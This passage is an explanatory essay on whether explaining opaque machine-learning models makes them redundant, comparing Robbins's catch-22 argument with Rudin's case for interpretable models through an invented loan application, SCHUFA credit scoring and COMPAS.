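# Whether explaining an AI makes it redundant, and when to replace an opaque model with an interpretable one

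## Opaque models, interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

In machine learning, a program learns from records of past cases how to predict the outcome of new ones. Lenders use these predictions in deciding on credit, courts in deciding on bail, and hospitals in reading scans. The resulting programs are called models, and many are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how they turn inputs into outputs. This matters most for high-stakes decisions, those that can seriously harm someone or infringe their rights, because the people affected usually want reasons. Some philosophers argue that anyone able to check a model's reasons already knows enough to decide without it. Others, mainly computer scientists, would still use machine learning but replace the opaque model with one people can read, since such a model, learned from the same data, often predicts about as well. Both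 positions rely on a few distinctions, which a loan application can illustrate.

### One application, decided three ways

In an invented example, a woman asks a bank to lend her 10,000 euros over four years, which would cost her 240 euros a month. She earns 2,800 euros a month after tax and already pays 600 a month on other debts. She has worked for the same employer for six years. She moved to her present address five months ago, and fourteen months ago she paid a bill that she had not paid after two reminders. Each of these facts is a consideration, something that counts for or against giving her the loan.

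Suppose the bank first uses hand-coded rules that its staff wrote, with nothing learned from data. It refuses anyone who has an outstanding bill or whose total repayments would exceed 35 percent of income, and accepts everyone else. Her bill is settled, and her repayments would total 600 plus 240, or 840 euros. That is 30 percent of her 2,800 euro income, so she gets the loan. Anyone can follow these rules, and if she wonders why the limit is 35 percent, someone at the bank chose it and could be asked.

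Next the bank tries a points table with a pass mark of 290.

| Consideration | Her situation | Her points | Possible points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills | One, settled 14 months ago | 135 | 100 to 264 |
| Time at current address | 5 months | 0 | 0 to 94 |
| Repayments as a share of income | 30 percent | 60 | 0 to 120 |
| Time with current employer | 6 years | 80 | 0 to 100 |
| Total | | 275 | |

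The points for the address and for unpaid bills are those published by the German credit bureau SCHUFA; the other two rows and the pass mark are made up. This time the bank refuses her by 15 points, and she can see where she lost them and work out what would help. In ten months, her bill will have been settled for two years, which is worth 152 points, and her time at the address will be worth at least 6. If nothing else changes, she will then have at least 298 points and pass.

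Unlike the hand-coded rules, the table has numbers that were learned from data. Say the bank has 50,000 old loans on file, each with the facts known on the day of the application and a note of whether the borrower repaid. A program tries out points, compares the resulting predictions with what happened, and adjusts the points until the errors are as small as it can get them. A recent move counts against applicants because recent movers defaulted more often in the old files, not because anyone at the bank decided that it should. SCHUFA similarly describes its own statistical methods as learning from examples "under human guidance". That guidance is considerable, since people choose which facts go in and what form the model may take.

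A model can be interpretable (built in a form that people can follow directly) whether people wrote it or an algorithm learned it from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) lists three if-then rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. One predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. An algorithm found this rule in the data, but it looks like a rule of thumb that an experienced official might have written.

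Finally, the bank uses a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations using numbers set during learning. This one takes 300 inputs, including two years of transactions on her account, and contains 200,000 such numbers. Its output is 0.13, an estimated 13 percent chance that she will default. The bank refuses anyone above 0.10, so it refuses her again. A person can read off little more than the inputs and the result. An employee could print out all 200,000 numbers, but would find none that stands for the move or the unpaid bill the way a row of the table does.

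### Too complicated, or kept secret

The network is opaque because it is too complicated to follow. Rudin points out that a model can also be opaque because the company that owns it keeps the formula secret. If the bank kept its four-row table secret, the applicant would know no more about the reasons for a refusal based on it than for one based on the network.

The SAFE Finance Blog recounts an Austrian case of this kind. A phone company declined to extend a woman's contract, at 10 euros a month, because of an automated credit evaluation by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for her score, the firm gave her one that showed excellent creditworthiness but refused to disclose more, saying the details were trade secrets. She could not tell whether the formula was a neural network or a simple sum. The difference matters for the remedy, because publishing a formula ends its secrecy but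 does almost nothing to make a complex one understandable, as the printout of 200,000 numbers shows.

A company can also publish one model and keep others hidden. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, reported that SCHUFA introduced a new score in March 2026 that consumers can calculate themselves. Points for twelve criteria add up to a total between 100 and 999, and SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent score for checking creditworthiness. Six months later, ntv's *Bericht* (2026) reported that the bureau also works with scores consumers cannot see. According to Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, research by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found several such models, including a separate score for mortgages. SCHUFA rejected the charge of opacity, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reported.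 Not all companies use the new score yet, either. SCHUFA stated in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about 25 percent of companies had moved to it from the older industry scores, and that it expected around half of all customers to use it by the end of 2026. Someone whom a shop turns down may therefore calculate their new score correctly without knowing whether the shop used it.

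Companies have a motive for keeping even simple models private, because competitors can easily copy them. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a way to give each refused applicant a true reason while revealing as little of the model as possible. Suppose one of a lender's rules is to refuse anyone with an income under 5,000. The lender tells a 20-year-old that it refuses people aged 20 or under with incomes under 5,000. This is true, but it conceals that the rule applies at every age. It is also likely to mislead, since the applicant may well expect turning 21 to help.

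### Degrees and kinds of interpretability

Many models are easier to understand than the network but harder to understand than the table. Rudin describes a spectrum from models in which people understand how all the inputs act together to models with only a light restriction on their form. For instance, the bank could train its network so that more debt never lowers the estimated risk. Its staff would then know this useful fact about the network, but not much else about how it works.

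The points table is near the readable end because it has few rows and each row counts separately. SCHUFA's older scores were worse on both counts. They used around 100 criteria, according to Hesse, and a single credit card application could involve six different factors, as a SCHUFA manager explained in heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, a report from before the launch. For the new score, SCHUFA planned to cut those six to two or three and to favour criteria where more of something always means more risk. Rudin cites the rule from psychology that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. Twelve criteria exceed that, but people can add them up on paper without holding them all in mind.

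What counts as interpretable also depends on the field. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model by constraints that suit its subject, and say that these can differ drastically between subjects. A short list of entries works well for a loan file because each entry means something by itself, but a model that used only five pixels of an X-ray would be unintelligible because single pixels mean nothing alone. For images, they prefer neural networks designed to compare a new image with earlier cases, so that a person can look at the comparison. Such networks are partly interpretable, since some of their calculations stay hidden. In medicine and criminal justice, people often use points systems small enough to memorise. Large collections of medical records suit additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the values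 read from the curves to make a prediction. Points systems are also additive models, but with steps in place of curves, and Zhong and colleagues describe this stepped form as currently the most common in financial risk scoring.

### Explanations added afterwards

A bank that wants to keep its network can apply a separate method to it after training and offer the result as the reason for a refusal. This is an after-the-fact explanation. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes the common types. Some methods, the best known being LIME and SHAP, score each input's contribution to the output. For the loan applicant, such a method might start from the average applicant's risk of 0.08, add 0.04 for the recent move and 0.03 for the settled bill, and subtract 0.02 for her six years in the same job, giving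 0.13. For pictures, heat maps colour the regions that mattered most to the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision: "You would have been accepted if your existing repayments had been 450 euros a month."

In this example the input scores point to the move and the counterfactual points to her debts. Both can be accurate, because they are answers to different questions. The bank can check the counterfactual by running the network again with 450 in place of 600, but input scores are harder to check. Unlike the points table, neither shows her the steps from her file to the refusal.

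Heat maps can leave out even more. Rudin shows two heat maps of one photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A person who saw only the first would probably think they understood why the network had recognised a dog.

An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes. Some explanations added afterwards are small models trained to imitate the large one. A small model that always agreed with the large one would make the large one unnecessary. If it agrees 90 percent of the time, Rudin observes, it is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the applicant cannot tell whether her case is one of those.

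Two models can also produce the same outputs from different inputs. American courts use COMPAS, a program whose workings are secret for commercial reasons, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to reproduce them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a simple model could use race to match the scores even if COMPAS never takes race as an input. She argues that ProPublica could not learn how COMPAS works from its own model, though she does not claim to know how it works either.

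### Explanation, cause and justification

Suppose the bank truthfully tells the applicant that her move lowered her score. She learns something about how the model works, but not that moving house makes people default. SCHUFA defends its address criterion by saying that "the statistics show" a higher risk of payment difficulties among people who have only lived somewhere for a short time. That is a correlation, and it could have several causes. For example, people move after a divorce or the loss of a job, and the divorce or job loss may lead to the unpaid bills. The prediction is equally good either way. Staying put would raise the applicant's score, but she can't tell from the table whether it would make her a safer borrower.

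She may also accept that the table works as described and still object to it. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), includes complaints of this kind collected from March to May 2026. One person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated the ordinary circumstances of being young as risk factors. (Full points for the address take 20 years, so a 22-year-old would need to have lived there since the age of two.) The federation chose striking cases, so they don't show how common such complaints are. But the people complaining were asking for a justification, meaning reasons that show a decision to be right, whether or not those reasons produced it. SCHUFA's statistics provide part of a justification, because they bear on whether the criterion helps to predict. They don't settle whether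 it is fair to use the criterion on a 22-year-old, and neither would a clearer view of the table. Garouani and colleagues concede that interpretable models in general show how a choice came about but not whether the criteria were reasonable.

A decision can also be justified without being explained. A loan officer could look at the file, decide that 840 euros a month is too much for someone who recently left a bill unpaid, and defend the network's refusal on that ground. That defence might be good even if the network's output depended on something else entirely.

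### Who wants reasons, and what they do with them

The officer using the system has to decide whether to follow it, and may have to defend that decision later. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) gives these as the two reasons users need explanations. Often the officer knows something that is missing from the data, for example that the applicant moved because her employer transferred her. With the points table, the officer can see that the move earned her 0 points and that she was 15 short, and can judge whether the transfer makes up the difference. With the network, the officer can't tell how much the move counted, and so doesn't know how far to correct for it. Rudin describes American judges in that position: they somehow have to combine the COMPAS score with the seriousness of the current crime, which COMPAS leaves out, and many may not know that it is missing. Interpretable models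 "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", as Rudin and colleagues write, so seeing inside a model can also lower the officer's opinion of it.

The applicant wants to know whether the bank got her facts right, whether she can contest the result, and what to do before she applies again. She may also want to know whether the system discriminates against people like her. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) contrasts this interest with the concerns of the organisation deploying the system, such as reducing costs. Reasons are of limited use to her if she cannot act on them. One person in the vzbv collection disputed the recorded age of their address, and reported that SCHUFA would correct it only if shown an official certificate, which costs money. Others could not find out why their rating had dropped when the new score was introduced,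 even though SCHUFA says people can calculate the new score without statistical expertise. This may be partly because they were comparing an interpretable score with an older one that they had never been able to interpret.

An auditor or regulator cares less about one applicant than about the bank's decisions as a whole, and wants records that show whether the bank has complied with the law. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formal documentation this requires may conflict with the simplicity that end users want. A two-line letter that serves the applicant well would be nearly useless to an auditor checking, for instance, whether the bank rejects people under 25 more often than their repayment records justify.

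The developer wants to find faults. If the network's estimates depend heavily on the day of the month when people apply, something has probably gone wrong with the data, and even a rough after-the-fact explanation may be enough to make the developer suspect this. Developers have also made the most use of such explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that explanations of single outputs went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists checking models before release, and seldom to end users.

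## The argument that explaining an AI makes it redundant

Around 2017, several expert groups published lists of ethical principles for AI. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six of these lists, which contained 47 principles in total. Most fell under four headings already used in medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's right to decide for themselves, and justice. But all six lists also called for people to be able to understand AI decisions and hold someone accountable for them, which the four headings did not cover. *AI4People* therefore added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines the questions "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?"

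The other principles partly depend on this one. People who don't understand what a system is doing can't tell whether it does good or harm, and they will struggle to hold anyone responsible for an unjust result if nobody knows how it happened. They also can't sensibly choose between deciding for themselves and leaving a decision to an AI unless they know how the AI would decide. Floridi and colleagues recommended that when AI makes "socially significant decisions", individuals should be able to get a plain and truthful explanation of how those decisions were made. A bank that refuses someone a loan because of a neural network's estimate would therefore owe that person an explanation of how the network reached the estimate.

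The philosopher Scott Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks this principle is misguided. He agrees that some decisions, including loan refusals, need reasons. His first objection is that the principle ties this need to AI, when it comes from the decision. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but doesn't mind when she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. It would be odd to require children to explain everything they do. Likewise, a loan refusal needs reasons whether it comes from an officer, a rule or a neural network, and a move in the board game Go needs none even if an AI chose it. He doubts that anyone who wrote such principles meant them to cover every use of AI, and the words "socially significant" suggest that Floridi's group did not. But he argues that once people have specified which decisions need explaining, the principle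 is no longer about AI.

The two sides differ only slightly so far. His more radical claim is about the decisions that do need explaining, and it depends on what the explanations are for.

### Reasons as a means of control

According to Robbins, the ethical purpose of an explanation is to keep a person in control. Someone who knows why a system reached a result can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. He borrows the phrase "meaningful human control" from debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners used it to insist that people must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force.

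Only some explanations give this kind of control. If his daughter explained the blow by describing how her arm moved, that would be true but useless, whereas "he took my favorite stuffed animal" would give her father a reason he could judge. A technical description of a network's calculations has the same problem as the description of the arm. A good track record doesn't give control either. If the best heart surgeon in the world left a sponge inside a patient, nobody would accept her reputation as the reason for leaving it there. The person in charge needs to know which considerations contributed to this particular result. A judge who is told that a prisoner is high-risk can accept the label if the reason is that she threatened to do more harm once free, and reject it if the reason is her dark skin.

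Robbins concludes that the explanation should go to the person using the system. A loan applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income usually can't tell whether they were high enough to justify a refusal, but a loan officer can. Cheon (2025) replies in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* that explanations are needed for trust as well as control. The people affected need good grounds for trusting the decision, so the duty to explain extends to them, although other duties can outweigh it (Cheon's example is accuracy in medical diagnosis). Robbins allows that applicants may need explanations for other ethical purposes, such as contesting a mistake or finding out what to change, but his main argument concerns only explanations used to check whether a decision is right.

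### The catch-22

In Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, an airman can stop flying bombing missions if he is insane, but he has to ask, and asking proves that he is sane. Robbins sees a similar trap for anyone who wants to use machine learning in a high-stakes decision. His redundancy argument can be laid out in six steps:

1. If a decision can seriously harm someone, a person must be able to check that it rests on acceptable considerations.
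2. Machine learning may therefore make such a decision only if it comes with an explanation that gives its considerations.
3. A person can check the explanation only by already knowing which considerations are acceptable for that kind of decision.
4. Anyone who knows this can write the acceptable considerations down as hand-coded rules.
5. If hand-coded rules can make the decision, nobody needs machine learning for it.
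6. So in high-stakes decisions, machine learning is either unacceptable, because nobody can check it, or redundant, because somebody can.

Robbins imagines a lender that spends millions replacing its opaque model with one that is just as powerful and also gives the considerations behind each decision. He thinks such a model is unlikely, but grants it for the sake of argument. The new model rejects one applicant for being short and living in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, and an employee who reads this overturns the decision. It accepts another for having little debt compared to savings and a high income compared to rent, and the employee approves. To tell the good explanation from the bad one, the employee had to know beforehand that debt, savings, income and rent are relevant to a loan, and that height and skin colour are not. Robbins argues that the lender could therefore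 simply have written rules that use the relevant facts.

The argument depends most on step 4. OsloMet's blog post *AI and explainability, a non-problem?*, which presents the argument as compelling, gives an example of a rule the lender might write: refuse anyone whose debt-to-income ratio exceeds 2, and accept everyone else. The employee in the example knew that debt matters, but did not need to know that the limit should be 2, or whether a long record of repaid loans should raise it. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, rejects the step for a related reason, which is that people can often judge whether someone decided on the right basis without being able to write down rules for deciding.

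In support of step 3, Robbins describes an AI that paints modern pictures and explains every brushstroke. Painters have no agreed list of considerations that justify a brushstroke, so nobody could use the explanation to reject a brushstroke. Robbins accepts that a curious viewer might still enjoy reading the explanation and that a painter might learn from it, but neither would be checking the AI's decisions.

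The painter's case suggests the objection that machine learning can find considerations nobody had thought of. Robbins answers with a medical example. Suppose an AI makes a diagnosis partly because the patient's eyes are a very specific colour. The doctor has no idea whether this is a good reason or an accident of the data, so the explanation can't justify the diagnosis, but it can prompt researchers to test whether that eye colour is associated with the disease. If it is, doctors and hand-coded rules can then use eye colour too, so the AI has contributed a discovery but still isn't needed to make the diagnoses.

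This reply narrows the conclusion, because it makes machine learning redundant only for making the decisions, not for the research behind them. The reply also works better for one striking discovery than for many small ones. A lender's old files may contain dozens of weak correlations, and the lender needs to know how strong each one is, not just whether it exists. If its staff measured them all and recorded the results, they would have something very like a points table learned from data, and it would be hard to say whether they had stopped using machine learning.

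### What machine learning would keep

Robbins concludes that organisations should not use machine learning for decisions that require an explanation. They can still automate those decisions, but only with hand-coded rules. They can use machine learning for everything else, which he insists is a great deal. For instance, when it flags a card payment as fraudulent, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the purchase. False alarms are annoying, but the customer can correct them, and people only need to know whether the software works better than the alternatives.

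He includes some medical uses, such as software that classifies a mole as malignant or not from a photograph. Patients whose moles it classifies as malignant have a biopsy. Dermatologists make the same first judgment by looking. They have rules of thumb about size, colour and shape, but find it difficult to describe what a malignant mole looks like. Nobody requires them to explain their judgments, so he sees no reason to require explanations from software that outperforms them. He knows that the software does worse on dark skin, but he regards this as a failure of accuracy. On this view, testing the software on patients with different skin colours would reveal the problem, but explaining one patient's result would not.

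Robbins's other medical example is a program that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2025) reports that up to 25 percent of cardiac arrests outside hospital go unrecognised in the first call. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes such a tool, trained on recorded calls to the dispatch centre in Copenhagen. One part transcribed the speech, a second part predicted from the text whether the call concerned a cardiac arrest, and the dispatcher received no explanation. Robbins reports that the program in his example was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. If it misses a case, he says, the patient is no worse off than without the program.

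That last claim is too strong, as he half admits in a footnote, because operators may come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the program raises the alarm. His figures don't settle the matter because they compare the program with the operators, and the comparison that matters for patients is between operators with the program and operators without it. More generally, Robbins concedes that it is very hard to establish that any system has no risk of causing harm, so the line between his two groups of decisions is less sharp than it looks in the examples.

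Hand-coded rules don't guarantee that anyone gets reasons either. Robbins notes that they are easy to explain unless the organisation chooses to hide them, and COMPAS, the American program for predicting arrests, shows that this exception can matter. Rudin says that COMPAS is not a machine learning model. Experts designed it from surveys and their own knowledge, and its documentation suggests that people would find the model interpretable if the company published it. COMPAS therefore does not learn from data, as Robbins recommends, but defendants still can't see how it works.

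### Why a perfect explanation would replace the model

Rudin's argument resembles the catch-22 but reaches a different conclusion. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation had perfect fidelity, it would equal the original, and "one would not need the original model in the first place". The original would also have been interpretable all along. So any such explanation of a truly opaque model must be wrong somewhere.

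If a consultant found a twelve-row points table that gave the same answer as the bank's network for every possible applicant, the bank could switch off the network and use the table. Nobody at the bank could have written the table from what they already knew, because its points came from the network, which learned from the bank's old loans. The bank would still be relying on machine learning, but no longer on an opaque model.

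| | Robbins in 2019 | Rudin |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A person who knows which considerations are acceptable | An explanation that matches the model exactly |
| What becomes redundant | Machine learning | The opaque model |
| What makes the decision instead | Hand-coded rules | An interpretable model, which may be learned from data |

The two arguments differ because Robbins, writing in 2019, compared only deep learning, meaning networks with many layers, and rules that people write by hand. He mentioned in a footnote that other kinds of machine learning exist, but did not ask whether some of them produce models people can read. Rudin's three-rule predictor of arrests is one such model. If a court used it, the judge could check its considerations even if nobody had known the rules beforehand.

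Rudin's reasoning also applies to the eye-colour example. She argues that if a pattern is important enough to improve an opaque model's predictions, an interpretable model might find and use it too. This is her reply to people who defend opaque models because they seem to uncover hidden patterns. She says "might" because the researcher needs the skill to build a model flexible enough to fit the data and simple enough to read. This takes computing time and knowledge of the subject, and many organisations have no one with the training. For high-stakes decisions, she thinks the extra work is worth doing to avoid a flawed model.

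Rudin's argument from perfect fidelity applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model, and some try to do much less. If the bank tells an applicant that the network would have accepted her with existing repayments of 450 euros a month, that can be exactly true of the network without being close to a replacement for it. Buijsman makes this point about counterfactual explanations in general, which correctly identify changes that would alter the output but leave most of the model unexplained. The argument also can't establish that a good interpretable model exists for a given task, so Rudin relies on separate evidence about accuracy for that.

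She would put the burden of proof on whoever sells or uses the opaque model. She proposes a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. They would therefore have to try those methods, and outsiders could judge whether any gain in accuracy was worth losing the reasons for each decision. Neither rule would do much to satisfy someone who accepted the catch-22, since both assume that a model learned from data can be a proper basis for high-stakes decisions.

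### Outputs that people can check for themselves

In his 2019 catch-22 argument, Robbins assumed that the lender had a trustworthy explanation. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) examined after-the-fact explanations of single outputs, such as those from LIME and SHAP. He concluded that they can help people learn but have no ethical value.

He begins by dividing outputs into verifiable and non-verifiable ones. People can check some verifiable outputs independently, for example by looking at a picture to see whether it contains a cat, or by doing a biopsy to see whether a mole is cancerous. Other outputs are verifiable because they contribute to winning or losing a game. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked strange at best, and that a human player had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. As the game went on, the move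 proved brilliant.

Non-verifiable outputs include what he calls ideals, where a system picks out the best of something. Even if a candidate recommended by a hiring program does well, the program may have rejected a better one. Members of a hiring committee can reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good, so there is no fact to compare the recommendation with. He also includes text and images produced by generative AI. People can and should check the factual claims in a generated text, but the text as a whole succeeds if it serves its purpose, and the considerations behind it don't matter.

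He argues that an explanation adds nothing to people's control when they can verify the output. A doctor with a biopsy result doesn't need to know that the software reacted to the edge of the mole. The explanation might still interest researchers, who could test whether such edges are a sign of cancer that they had overlooked. Chess players would also learn from an explanation of why a program prefers a certain move. He counts this as a benefit to knowledge.

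Ideals are harder, because the considerations are what people need to judge. But an after-the-fact explanation translates the model's patterns into human terms, and readers can't check the translation against the original patterns. Robbins compares the method to an outside committee that sees who applied for a job and who got it, then guesses at the hiring committee's reasons without speaking to its members. The guess could easily miss what matters most. For example, a lender would not give its model the applicants' race, but the model might use some combination of address, name and other facts that stands in for race. If people have no word for the combination, an explanation in their words may not reveal it.

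The computer scientist Rayid Ghani had earlier made a similar distinction but reached the opposite conclusion. Xu (2021) reports in *AI Makes Decisions We Don’t Understand. That’s a Problem* that Ghani thinks explanations matter most where people can't verify the output, for example in predicting who will be unemployed for a long time. He acknowledges that if people understood such problems well enough to know whether an explanation was correct, "we wouldn't need a computer to help us solve that problem". He still expects explanations to help with sanity checks. If a model's predictions about patients depended heavily on the day of the week they were admitted, a hospital would know that something was wrong with either the model or its own care. This seems right, because people can recognise some bad reasons without a complete list of good ones, but an explanation method with poor fidelity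 could hide a bad reason or invent one.

The division into verifiable and non-verifiable decisions is also not entirely clean. Robbins treats a loan refusal as non-verifiable, yet a bank does find out whether the people it accepts repay, though never whether the people it refuses would have. A woman turned down because of an estimated 13 percent risk can't show that she would have paid, while the bank can point to thousands of accepted borrowers for whom its estimates were about right. Similarly, a biopsy checks the software when it classifies a mole as malignant, but if it classifies the mole as benign and the doctor sends the patient home, there is no biopsy and a mistake may go unnoticed for a long time. In both cases, people can verify one kind of answer much more easily than the other, and the mistakes that are hardest to detect affect the person who was refused or sent home.

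Robbins ends the paper by advising people to avoid black-box models wherever interpretability is required. In 2019 he advised giving up machine learning for such decisions. The new advice is closer to Rudin's position, because an interpretable model learned from data would satisfy it as well as hand-coded rules would. He mentions decision trees, which are chains of if-then questions, as models whose every output people can trace. His example approves a loan for anyone earning over 5,000 euros a month, or over 3,000 with no debt. But he sets such models aside because his subject is explanations added afterwards, and he doesn't say whether a tree learned from data would escape the catch-22.

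### Giving up reasons, learning or opacity

A bank, court or hospital may want three things from a system that makes high-stakes decisions: reasons that people can check, the ability to learn from past cases, and the freedom to use whichever model predicts best, even an opaque one. After-the-fact explanations seem to offer all three. If Robbins and Rudin are right that nobody can rely on such explanations to check a decision, the organisation has to give up at least one of the three.

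The bank can give up on providing reasons, keep its network, and defend it by pointing to its results. Those who hold that accuracy is enough would allow this. The applicant from the earlier example would learn only that her estimated risk was over the limit. She could ask whether the bank had her facts right, but neither she nor the loan officer could check how the network had used them.

The bank can give up machine learning, as Robbins proposed in 2019, and go back to the rules its staff wrote. Under those rules the applicant gets the loan, and anyone could check the decision. But the bank would ignore any patterns in its old files that its staff had not already noticed, and it might lend to more people who can't repay.

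Or the bank can give up its opaque model, as Rudin proposes, and use a points table learned from the old files. The applicant would then see where she lost points. The bank would have to pay to build the table and might lose some accuracy. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, expect such losses in some cases, in medicine and elsewhere, and argue that facing them openly is better than relying on explanations added afterwards.

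The original catch-22 includes only the first two options, so it seems to force a choice between reasons and AI. The third option is available only when someone can build an interpretable model that predicts well enough for the decision.

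## Testing whether the argument applies to a given decision

The redundancy argument depends on the assumption that people who can check an AI's considerations can also write them down as rules. If people can check the considerations behind a decision but cannot write the rules, machine learning is not redundant for that decision. Robbins replies to each of several objections to this assumption, but some of the replies work only for certain decisions.

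### Judging reasons without being able to write the rules

Buijsman objects that people often judge well by standards they can't state. Almost anyone can recognise a cat in a photograph and tell whether someone else recognised it on a sensible basis, such as its face rather than the cushion it was lying on. But it is very hard to write a definition that covers all cats and nothing else. Similarly, a passenger can tell whether the driver braked for a good reason, but would struggle to describe everything a driver does. Buijsman adds that people turned to machine learning because they could not write down exact rules for abilities like these.

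Robbins can answer both examples. Naming the animal in a photograph harms nobody, so it needs no reasons. Driving can kill people, but he points out that people may not need a say in each of a self-driving car's decisions to keep control of it, because a human driver can't regain concentration in time to intervene. The objection is a problem for Robbins only if it involves a decision that is serious, slow enough for someone to check, and hard to reduce to rules.

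Lending might be one such case. Suppose the bank's network lowers an applicant's estimated risk because she belongs to a savings club. She and eleven friends each pay in 50 euros a month and take turns to collect the 600, and she hasn't missed a payment in two years. A loan officer who reads this in an explanation sees at once why it matters, since someone that reliable with her friends' money may well be careful with a bank's too. But the officer would not have included savings clubs in any rule, having never thought of them.

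The best reply, like the one Robbins gave about eye colour, is that the bank can write a rule for savings clubs now that the officer knows about them. That works if officers soon stop finding new considerations. If they have read 500 explanations and still keep finding good ones, their rules will always be missing some. Robbins himself says that hand-coded automation is limited by what its designers could think of and may make terrible decisions in novel situations. The bank could send unusual applications to a person, but a program that looks only at income and debts would not detect that a savings club member's application was unusual.

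### Knowing what matters but not how much

Suppose the surprises do stop, and the officers agree on five yes-or-no considerations that all count in an applicant's favour. The bank will give a whole number of points from 0 to 5 for each "yes" and lend to anyone who scores at least 8. Each consideration has six possible weights, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6, or 7,776, possible points tables. Here are two of them, applied to the woman from the earlier example, assuming she has no savings, and to a man whose circumstances are the reverse of hers.

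| Approved consideration | Woman | Man | Points in table A | Points in table B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayments at most 35 percent of income | Yes | No | 5 | 3 |
| At least two years with the same employer | Yes | No | 4 | 2 |
| No bill paid late in the past two years | No | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| At least two years at the same address | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Savings worth three months' repayments | No | Yes | 2 | 3 |
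| Woman's total | | | 9 | 5 |
| Man's total | | | 5 | 9 |

With table A the bank lends to the woman and refuses the man, and with table B it does the opposite. Of all 7,776 tables, 648 would have it lend to both, 3,240 to neither, 3,240 to only the man and 648 to only the woman. So half of the tables lead the bank to lend to just one of the two applicants, although every table uses only considerations the officers approved.

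The figure of 7,776 somewhat overstates the bank's choice. One of the tables gives no points for anything, and others assign different points but pass the same people. For example, anyone with two "yes" answers passes whether each earns 4 points or 5. But if the bank requires every consideration to be worth at least one point, it still has 3,125 tables, and 1,920 of them separate the woman from the man.

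An employee who checked only whether the considerations were on the approved list would approve the explanations from either table, and so could not choose between the tables. Under table A, the bank would tell the man it refused him because his repayments were too high and his job too new. Under table B, it would tell the woman it refused her because she had paid a bill late, moved recently and saved nothing.

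Robbins can reply that he means a better-informed checker, a loan officer who knows how much debt is too much. An expert who can judge amounts as well as considerations could presumably write the amounts down too. This reply is convincing when one consideration settles the matter, as when an applicant's debts are so high that the bank would refuse the loan regardless. Robbins uses such a case, but adds that machine learning decisions are rarely that simple. In other cases, the expert would need to know whether a late bill outweighs six years in the same job. That depends on how often people with both have repaid, which is more likely to be recorded in the bank's files than known by the expert.

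The bank could also pick the weights itself, without learning anything from data. If it gave 4 points for every "yes", for example, it would lend to both applicants. This might work tolerably well, but the bank would have to test other tables on its 50,000 old loans to find out whether any would work better. An ordinary laptop could quickly try all 7,776 possible tables and keep the one with the fewest errors. This is a very simple kind of machine learning, and it produces a five-row table that any officer can read. Here the redundancy argument counts against the neural network but not against learning from data.

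People would still have to decide how many reliable borrowers the bank is willing to turn away to avoid one default, because the files don't contain the answer. The computer needs that number to find the table with the "fewest errors", since wrongly refusing someone and wrongly accepting someone have different consequences.

### Checking an answer that someone else found

Sometimes people know exactly what makes an answer right, including how much weight each criterion gets, and still can't produce one. One example is finding two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,633. The obvious method is to divide by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, and it first works on the 24th try, with 89. Someone who is given the answer, 89 times 97, can check it with one multiplication. If the two factors were ten-digit primes, the same method could take up to 455 million divisions,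 but the check would still be one multiplication that a patient person could do on paper.

Recent mathematics offers more impressive examples. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts how the mathematician Levent Alpöge used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. Mathematicians had been studying the conjecture since 1939. It implied that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is constant and not zero for a set of polynomial formulas, the outputs of those formulas determine the inputs. monkfrom.earth's *A Mathematician Used Claude Fable to Find a Counterexample* describes the three polynomials the model found, whose determinant is always minus two, and three different inputs that all give the same output. Anyone who has taken a university calculus course can check this by working out the determinant and putting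 in the three inputs.

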